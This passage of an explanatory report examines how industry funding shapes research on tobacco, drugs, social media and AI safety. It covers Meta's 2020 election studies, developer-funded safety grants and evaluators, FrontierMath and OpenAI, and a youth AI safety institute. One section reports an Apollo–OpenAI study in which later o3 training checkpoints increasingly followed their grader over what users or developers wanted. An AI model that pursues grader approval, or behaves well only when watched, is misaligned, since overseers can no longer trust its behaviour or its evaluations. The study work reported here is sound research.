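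A larger problem is that the definition of a tie is so broad. Past collaboration was the most common kind. A *PNAS* article about Facebook could count as tied because a sociologist who worked on it had written one paper with a Microsoft employee four years earlier, even if Microsoft paid nothing and the earlier paper had nothing to do with social media. One such person among all the authors, editors and reviewers is enough for an article to count toward the 80% figure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that no more than a fifth of the articles are likely to be independent of industry "influence", but they counted ties, which are only opportunities for influence.

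There are also errors in the other direction, because public records omit most consulting, shareholdings and unrestricted gifts. It is hard to say which errors are larger. Outsiders can't check the count, because the team withheld its dataset to avoid identifying individuals. Two of the four researchers disclose modest ties of their own, including one to a centre that has received money from Microsoft.

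### Which questions the companies support

The team grouped articles that cited much of the same earlier work to see whether ties were more common in some subjects than others. This produced five groups: misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. Ties were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, much of which consists of experiments on why people share false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, which deals more with the structure of networks and how things spread through them. In the other three groups, ties were about as common as they were overall.

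This pattern would suit the companies. If false news spreads because users are careless, the remedy is to warn or educate them, whereas the remedy for a problem with how the platform works may be to change the product. Coca-Cola similarly paid for research on exercise instead of diet. The misinformation group also had nearly twice as many articles as the platform group and received more public attention in total, although other scientists cited each of its articles half as often.

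Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed what researchers worked on or selectively funded people who already worked on it. A more innocent explanation is that network researchers may be able to use public data or mathematical models and so need less help from companies. If companies simply avoided dangerous subjects, ties should also have been rare in mental health research, but they were not.

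The finding concerns which questions researchers ask. The team did not classify any article's conclusions as good or bad for the companies, so there is no equivalent of the tables for passive smoking or sugary drinks. Articles with industry ties could be just as accurate as the others, and just as critical of the platforms. Heiss and Freiling call for reviews that compare results as well as topics.

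### Meta's collaboration on the 2020 election

The best-documented case of research that depends on a platform is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 other academics.

The terms were much better than in the tobacco industry's projects. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, threatened privacy or was not feasible. Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. The team registered its analysis plans before it had the data.

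The academics took no pay from Meta, but the company covered the costs of the research, such as recruitment and participants' fees. Its staff also processed the raw data, using code that the academics reviewed. Some of the academics already had ties to the company. In the disclosures for Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers, Stroud and Tucker both list research funding from Meta, and Stroud lists paid consulting. These disclosures are unusually thorough and even include meals at company events.

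The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three reported experiments in which the team changed what consenting users saw for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. Facebook users with the new feed spent less time on the platform. They saw 43% less uncivil content but 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. In another experiment, removing reshared posts cut political news by more than half and reduced people's knowledge of the news, but again had no significant effect on polarisation.

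In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people became more extreme around the 2020 US election because they mostly saw posts from their own side. They reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources to 36.2% for about half of 23,377 users, compared with 53.7% for the rest. None of their eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political adverts from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the same election and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

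These null results suit Meta. They are also good evidence on the team's question of whether changing one feature of the feed for a few months changes adults' political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of years of use, and that reducing like-minded posts may help less than increasing them would hurt.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that taking a break from a platform that everyone else still uses is like being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. If Facebook makes a whole society angrier, changing one person's feed will not reveal it. The American Cancer Society made much the same objection to Enstrom and Kabat's study.

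They also object to how the project handled a borderline result. When some users left Facebook before the election, votes for Donald Trump in that group fell by 2.6%. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, was 0.015. Adjusting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Meta's own researchers had accepted anything below 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. The adjustment is good practice when a study has many outcomes, so this is a better criticism of the well-being study than of the election project. But a p-value of 0.076 is still weak evidence of an effect, and reporting it as evidence of no effect would be a mistake.

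### "Independence by permission"

The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews with members of the two teams. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it was "independence by permission" and should not be a model for later collaborations.

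In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said that some academics wanted to invent new features for the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta would allow only simpler changes. The terms let Meta decide what was feasible, and it may have rejected the new features on those grounds. This power gives a company considerable control over what gets tested.

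The academics also didn't always know what they could ask for. One team requested data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that providing such data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

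Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected the experimental papers to be the least likely to show large effects. The academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. The first headlines were mostly about null results.

Meta then promoted its own reading of the studies. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone. *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Stroud and Tucker could control their papers but not what Meta said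 about them, although when they protested, the company gave up its plan to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

### The changes to the feed during the study

The most serious dispute concerns temporary changes that Meta made to Facebook's feed after the election, while the experiments were running, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such changes and note that Guess and colleagues did not report them. The usual feed was the control condition in that experiment, so Meta had altered what the chronological feed was being compared with.

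Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one. (This is the same difference as the 68.8% increase, but calculated relative to the chronological feed.) Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to show that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. They concluded that the temporary measures might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

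A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. Suppose the two measures are comparable and the 24% fall applied to the whole experiment. Without the changes, the usual feed's share of untrustworthy content, relative to the chronological feed's, would have been:

(1 − 0.409) ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.78

The usual feed would still have had about 22% less untrustworthy content, so the result points in the same direction, but the difference shrinks by nearly half. This estimate probably overstates the problem, since the election came almost six weeks into a 13-week experiment. But a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

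It is less clear whether the changes explain the null results on attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary feed polarises people more than the emergency feed did, the experiment could have missed the harm. But news made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw, so the changes may have had little effect on attitudes.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's conduct to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. The comparison is apt in that Meta restored the old feed in March 2021, so the published results describe a product that no longer existed. But it unfairly implies that Meta acted to influence the research, which nobody has shown, and Meta had an obvious reason to act after a disputed election. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, Meta says that it made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. If so, the academics share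 responsibility for leaving them out of the papers. The editor in chief of *Science* said that no correction was warranted but that readers should know about the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Nicole Krause and colleagues wrote that collaborations like this project gave companies control over how variables were coded and helped absolve the platforms of responsibility. Two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), strongly rejected both claims in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

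The academics decided how to analyse the data, but Nyhan and colleagues relied on Facebook's internal software to estimate whether each user was liberal or conservative, and on Facebook's list of sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. They compared the political estimates with what users said about themselves, and outside researchers can apply to a University of Michigan archive to reanalyse the project's data. But nobody can repeat the experiments on Facebook's feed without Meta's help. Even Bagchi and colleagues used data supplied by Meta to find the effect of the emergency changes, and the company has not updated that dataset since 2022.

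## AI developers as funders of outside safety research

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and sell advanced AI models. Outside safety researchers, who study the risks of AI but don't work for the developer, depend on these companies much as social media researchers depend on Meta. Anyone can pay to test a released model, but only the developer can let outsiders study a model before its release or partway through training. Large experiments also need more computing power than most universities can afford.

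Developers supply money, access or both. The main arrangements in late 2026 are:

| Arrangement | What developers give | Who chooses the research | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK government fund) | £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, in a £27 million total | UK AI Security Institute, with expert reviewers | No funder veto announced |
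| AI Safety Fund | Part of a total of just over $10 million, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | A separate institute until 2025, now the developers' own industry body | The fund promised public results |
| METR (nonprofit evaluator) | Free use of models, but no money | METR | METR, within confidentiality limits |
| Apollo Research (evaluator) | Fees at market rates | Apollo and its client | Apollo, which redacts sensitive information |

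### Grants through intermediary funders

An intermediary funder takes money from industry but decides independently which research to support. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, does this through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the project's total funding.

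OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects are selected and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can get grants. The selection process makes this believable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applicants sought funding and the institute shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and 60 were funded. Neither announcement mentions any right for funders to review papers before publication.

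A company can still influence research by choosing which fund to support. OpenAI gave to a fund for alignment rather than, say, one for research on how chatbots affect lonely people. Even if every grantee is free to publish anything, alignment will get more attention than it otherwise would. OpenAI says it gave because outsiders should explore ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. If the institute pursues that aim, the grants could make research more diverse.

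The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven members of the Alignment Project's advisory board. One works at Google DeepMind, and another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the first grants. The UK AI Security Institute describes the moderation board separately from the advisory board, so neither tie is evidence that an adviser influenced an award. The government promised a second funding round for summer 2026, but according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year.

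The AI Safety Fund has become less separate from its sponsors over time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered it at first. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a first round in which the fund invited researchers to apply, with results to appear on a public website. The fund would pay only for research on already deployed models, which excluded the unreleased models that outsiders are least able to study without a developer's help.

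Meridian, which ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. In December, the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals, on subjects including biological threats, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents. The fund had called for proposals in late 2024, while Meridian was still running it, so it is unclear how much of the selection the forum did. Tobacco executives picked projects more favourable to their industry than outside reviewers did, but nobody has made a similar comparison of the AI Safety Fund's grants before and after the forum took over, and there may be too few grants for a useful one.

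For some grantees, the money is a small part of their income. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, received one of the 11 grants, which would be worth about $450,000 each if they were equal. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the fund among several principal supporters. A $450,000 grant would be about 1.5% of what FAR.AI raised in 2025, so the organisation could lose it without much difficulty.

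### Evaluators' rules on payment

Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often before release. They need the developer's cooperation, and their findings can embarrass it.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, accepts no money from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, who charge for model use by the token, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying them, much of METR's work would become more expensive.

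METR says that in its reports on companies, it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. But outsiders can't see everything about its relationships with developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that it sorts information, including information about its funding and those relationships, into six levels of confidentiality. Some secrecy is unavoidable if developers are to show METR unreleased models.

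Apollo Research charges developers a fair market price for evaluating their models. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars any payment that depends on the outcome, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. Beyond its evaluation contracts, Apollo accepts no "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

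Two weeks after Apollo published these rules, the Frontier Model Forum named it one of the 11 grantees of the AI Safety Fund. The grant may not break the rules, since the fund is not a developer and Apollo may have won the grant earlier. But part of the fund's money came from developers whose models Apollo could be testing.

Even if payment can't depend on an evaluation's outcome, a developer that can choose among evaluators may prefer one whose last report caused it less trouble, and evaluators know this. Apollo's commercial ties are growing. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and had raised money from investors. It is building products to monitor AI agents and wants the leading developers and users of agents as early customers. A developer could then pay Apollo for both evaluations and software.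 To protect its mission, Apollo reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations.

Developers also help people training to be safety researchers. MATS's *Financial Transparency* records that in March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS, a research training programme, an estimated $120,000 worth of access to its models. Some developers run their own fellowships. Anthropic pays its fellows for several months, and its staff supervise their projects. Such fellows are much closer to employees than to university researchers with grants, and may hope for a job at the end.

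### Donations from staff and early investors

An evaluator that refuses money from companies may still receive it from their shareholders. Employees of AI developers often hold shares in their employer, so they can gain from findings that favor it even if the company had no role in the gift.

METR has tightened its policy on donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier that METR was open to them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. The old limit was generous, since a group that got almost half of its income from such donors would be in serious trouble if they stopped giving.

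Outsiders can't easily add up what employees give. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, lists only donations of at least $70,000, so a smaller gift from an OpenAI engineer would not appear.

Early investors matter more because they fund so much of the field. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. All three organisations support FAR.AI. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 alone, about three times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project.

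If these donors still hold their shares, they have a conflict of interest, though they do not necessarily choose the projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a changing group of independent assessors recommends its grants, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants. A smaller committee that includes Tallinn also makes some grants on its own initiative. METR accepts money from Schmidt Sciences and money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its ban on money from companies does not exclude people who have invested in them.

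### FrontierMath and OpenAI's late disclosure

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI models on a fixed set of very difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it and signed agreements to keep them secret. Epoch AI did not mention in the announcement that OpenAI was funding the benchmark.

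On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3 and promoted its score on FrontierMath. The Decoder reports that o3 solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". Like the acknowledgement in Lee's paper on Japanese wives, this was true but left out what readers most needed to know, in this case that OpenAI had most of the problems and answers. That became public in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying.

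Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising as a "holdout set" for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

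Epoch has given slightly different accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, first wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch later said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming OpenAI. In that case, the contract does not excuse Epoch's failure to tell many contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have told them systematically.

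OpenAI's access to the answers matters because it could have trained o3 on them. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that it would not, which outsiders could not check. Access can also inflate a score without any training on the answers. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 25%, and tests them all on the same 250 problems. Luck will make some versions score higher than others. If their successes are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 30%, and the company may report that figure in good faith. (These numbers are invented, and real versions of a model tend to solve the same problems, which makes the effect smaller.)

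Luck of this kind could not explain a rise from 2% to 25%, so o3 was probably a real advance unless OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. Rival developers did not have the problems, so they could not use them to compare versions of their own models.

Some contributors had a different objection. They had hoped to help warn the public of dangerous abilities, but a company that can test every version of a model against hard problems may build those abilities sooner. One commenter thought the benefit of informing the world probably outweighed this risk. The mathematicians could not judge this for themselves without knowing who would get their work.

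The amount OpenAI paid remains undisclosed. A commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate the benchmark's cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents. In early January 2026, it and OpenAI were backing rival California ballot measures on children's use of AI. On 9 January, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their proposals into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense had written. The act would require AI companies to estimate users' ages, prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent, and undergo independent safety audits.

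Four months later, on 5 May, Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to set safety standards for the AI products children use, test those products and publish the results. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and has a budget of $20 million a year. Its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls OpenAI), wealthy individuals and charitable foundations.

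The institute has sole responsibility for its standards, research and evaluations, and "complete editorial independence over published results". Current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations can't join its board of advisers, though former ones can. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests. This openness about the conflict of interest distinguishes the institute from most of the front groups that worked for tobacco and drinks companies.

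The institute lists its funders without saying how much each gives. The amounts matter because losing a sponsor that supplies 40% of the budget could force the institute to dismiss staff, while losing one that supplies 5% would have little effect. The institute's managers would know this even if nobody at the sponsoring company asked for a better rating.

Common Sense's record of rating its sponsors' products is mildly encouraging. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Common Sense had rated OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". Google is not among the listed funders, and Gemini's product for schools was also rated "high risk", while xAI's Grok was rated an "unacceptable risk". Common Sense had already assessed ChatGPT and Claude by the time it launched the institute, so these ratings can't show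 how the institute treats its funders. A better test will be whether later ratings of ChatGPT and Claude become more lenient than those of similar products from companies that don't fund the institute.

Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, wished the institute luck but was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". He was responding to Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Washington Post* columnist who had joined the institute and wrote that its funders have no say over what it publishes. Fowler added that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Post* had never affected his criticism of Amazon. That may well be true, but it is one writer's account of his own independence. Selective funding could influence the institute even if every employee were as independent as Fowler says he is, because companies can decide each year whether to keep paying.

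Bruce Reed, Common Sense's head of AI, told Hendrix that companies "have no say in the tests" and often yell at Common Sense about its ratings. He also said that the institute would not do advocacy, although Common Sense would continue to campaign for rules on AI. The two are not very separate, since Reed speaks for both. Common Sense rates OpenAI's products, and within about a year it also campaigned alongside the company and took money from the foundation that controls it. There is no public evidence that the money changed a rating or the ballot measure. Finding out what each side gave up in the merger would require comparing the merged measure with the two earlier proposals.

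### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured how much AI research industry pays for, which subjects companies study and how often company staff appear as authors.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examines 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and uses their acknowledgements to identify industry funding. The share of papers funded by industry rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. These are minimum figures, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding, and free computing or model access may not appear in the acknowledgements.

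Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for those with no declared funding. The team's headline comparison, that 12% of industry-funded papers and 4% of other funded papers had a high citation impact, is less reliable. It appears to divide each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. It was 570 for the 4,801 industry-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 others:

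570 ÷ 4,801 ≈ 12%

893 ÷ 25,190 ≈ 4%

An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while the others needed 893. The gap in medians does not have this problem, but it may exist because companies fund researchers who were already prominent. Funding type also predicts citations only weakly. The correlation was 0.133, which explains less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% that the team reports.

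The paper's title also refers to the "greater insularity" of industry-funded work. Industry-funded papers did cite one another slightly more than other papers cited them, but the tendency to cite papers with the same type of funding was even stronger among publicly funded papers and unfunded papers.

To compare the subjects that companies and universities choose, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses. Papers with authors from several institutions counted partly towards each. The percentages below are shares of each group's generative AI papers after this adjustment:

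| Subject | Companies (1,527 papers) | Universities (3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies paid relatively little attention to misinformation and medicine, but twice as much attention to errors as universities did. This would fit commercial motives, because customers notice a product's errors. Universities may also study medicine more because many have hospitals. Across all the high-risk subjects, the shares were 4% for companies and 6% for universities, so the neglect that Strauss and colleagues criticise is nearly as common among academics. Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability overall, compared with 12% for universities. Most of the companies' safety work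 concerned how models behave before release.

The comparison is between company employees and university employees. It does not show what happens when a company pays a university researcher, who would count as academic.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. In 28% of them, at least one author listed a company affiliation. The share was more than a third in 2024, and it was higher at the leading conferences than at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg treat every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but readers can see these ties on the first page of each paper. The field's main professional association does not require authors to declare conflicts, so grants, consulting and shareholdings can stay hidden, and the study could not count them. Bak-Coleman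 and colleagues searched public records for undisclosed ties in social media research, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI safety research.

Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study on a topic closer to AI safety. It found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. This figure doesn't show what the papers concluded.

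No study appears to have compared the conclusions of AI safety research by funder, so the size of any funding effect in this field is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by applying the usual blinded method to studies of the same risk in the same models. They would first have to decide which conclusions favor a developer, which is less obvious for AI than for cigarettes.

### Unwelcome findings published with a developer's help

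Developers sometimes help outsiders publish findings that reflect badly on their products. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whatever is grading it. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a score for each attempt at a task and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

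The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. This is unwelcome because OpenAI relies on such training, and a model that mainly pursues good grades may behave well only when it expects someone to check.

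Apollo could not have done this experiment without OpenAI, because only OpenAI had the unfinished versions of o3. OpenAI's staff also took part, so it was a collaboration rather than fully outside research. METR has also published reviews of companies' own safety work, including Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage (METR).

These publications show that developers don't suppress every unfavourable result, but they can't show how often suppression happens. Similarly, Merck's own trial revealed the heart attacks among Vioxx patients, even though drug trials as a whole favour their sponsors. Judging the developers' record would require knowing how many joint projects they began, how many produced unfavourable results and how many of those results were published. Nobody has published those numbers, and drug researchers could estimate the equivalent figures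 only after companies had to register trials before starting them.

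## How the bias arises and how large it is across the cases

Nobody has measured the funding effect in AI safety research, but the older cases show that a sponsor can influence a study at any stage, from choosing the question to promoting the finished paper. At most stages, this can happen without anyone lying.

### Mechanisms by stage of research

Sponsors can first introduce bias when they choose which questions to fund. Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise is the best-documented case, but tobacco companies did much the same when they backed Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who studied asbestos. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, point out that his methods were sound and that asbestos does cause lung cancer. The companies valued the finding because it gave them something other than smoking to blame for the disease. Researchers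 in this position can be entirely honest, and the public may benefit from what they find.

A sponsor can also introduce bias without dishonesty by choosing whom to pay. The best evidence for this is the history of heart drugs in the 1980s, described below.

Bias can next enter through a study's design. This is best documented in the antipsychotic trials, where the choice of doses and comparators favored the sponsor's drug. Technology companies can similarly influence a study's results through the choice of outcome to measure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study by Twitter (now X) of whether notes written by users reduce the spread of misleading posts. It measured the fall in sharing only after a note had appeared, by which time most of the sharing had already happened. Such choices can be innocent or deliberate, and the published paper may not reveal which.

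Researchers usually have several reasonable ways to analyse the same data, and a sponsor can look for the one that gives the answer it wants. In a talk to the National Academies, Michaels described US government studies that linked diesel exhaust to lung cancer in miners. He said the industry's consultants obtained the raw data under a law on access to federally funded research, then changed the assumptions until the positive result became negative. This is a critic's account, and reanalysis is a normal part of science. A consultant who reports every version has done nothing wrong, but reporting only the version the client likes is misleading even if every number is correct.

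Companies can leave disappointing results unpublished, as seems to have happened with many antidepressant trials. In most fields this breaks no rule, but it becomes deception when a company knows of a danger and hides it. Four Meta employees have accused their company of this, and gave the US Congress documents that they say show Meta suppressing research on risks to children, including children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

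Bias can also enter at a separate stage, when authors word their conclusions, because they can describe an accurate result generously or vaguely without saying anything false. The clearest example is the tobacco-funded review of cot death, whose drafts show that the conclusion softened after executives commented.

The last stage is promotion. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" that stressed studies favorable to the industry. The tobacco industry also sent doctors and researchers a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". Research with company ties may also reach a larger audience without such a campaign. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that research articles about social media had about twice the impact if they had company ties, though better data or more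 famous authors could explain the difference, as could publicity.

Only a few of the practices in these cases depend on deception. Ghostwriting and front groups work because readers don't know the sponsor's role. Fabricated data, as in the tobacco-funded ventilation study, is rare in these cases.

### Selective funding without corruption

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that a company can bias a whole field without changing what any researcher thinks. Their example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias). Cardiologists believed that arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives.

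Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed this idea in 1979, but he warned that the drugs could sometimes make arrhythmias worse. His group tested drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more optimistic and measured whether a drug suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure the prevention of cardiac deaths.

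With industry funding, researchers who used the quick method published a great deal. They wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and scientists without such funding began to use the method too. In 1989, a large randomised trial counted deaths and found that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

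Morganroth had held the same views before companies paid him, and several industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. But this doesn't completely rule out pressure from the companies. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Other researchers could have concluded that they would lose their funding if they did the same.

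Holman and Bruner think three conditions are enough to produce this kind of bias: researchers use different methods, the field rewards productivity, and companies can choose whom to fund. A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a product is harmful and 100 researchers study it, publishing one paper each. Fifty use a method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and fifty use one that detects it 20% of the time. The number of papers that report harm is:

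(50 × 0.8) + (50 × 0.2) = 40 + 10 = 50 out of 100

Now a company funds only the second group, so that each of its members publishes three papers instead of one:

(50 × 0.8) + (150 × 0.2) = 40 + 30 = 70 out of 200

The share of papers that report harm has fallen from 50% to 35%, although nobody has changed a method or misreported a result. Anyone who sorted the papers by funding would find a large funding effect, with 80% of the sponsored papers and 20% of the rest reporting "no harm", a relative risk of 4.0.

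The bias could also persist after the funding ends. Suppose all the researchers retire, and the 100 newcomers learn their methods from them in proportion to how much each published. Three-quarters of the papers used the insensitive method, so 75 newcomers will use it too. If the company then stops paying and everyone goes back to publishing one paper each, the share of papers reporting harm stays at 35%.

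Holman and Bruner built a simulation on the same principle. Its 20 researchers compare giving a drug with withholding it. Withholding it is slightly better, succeeding 50% of the time against 45% for giving it, but each researcher's method makes each option look somewhat better or worse than it is. In every round, the researchers run trials of whichever option they currently favour, then update their beliefs from their own results and those of their contacts. Occasionally a researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies the method of someone still in the field and is more likely to copy a productive researcher. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set amount.

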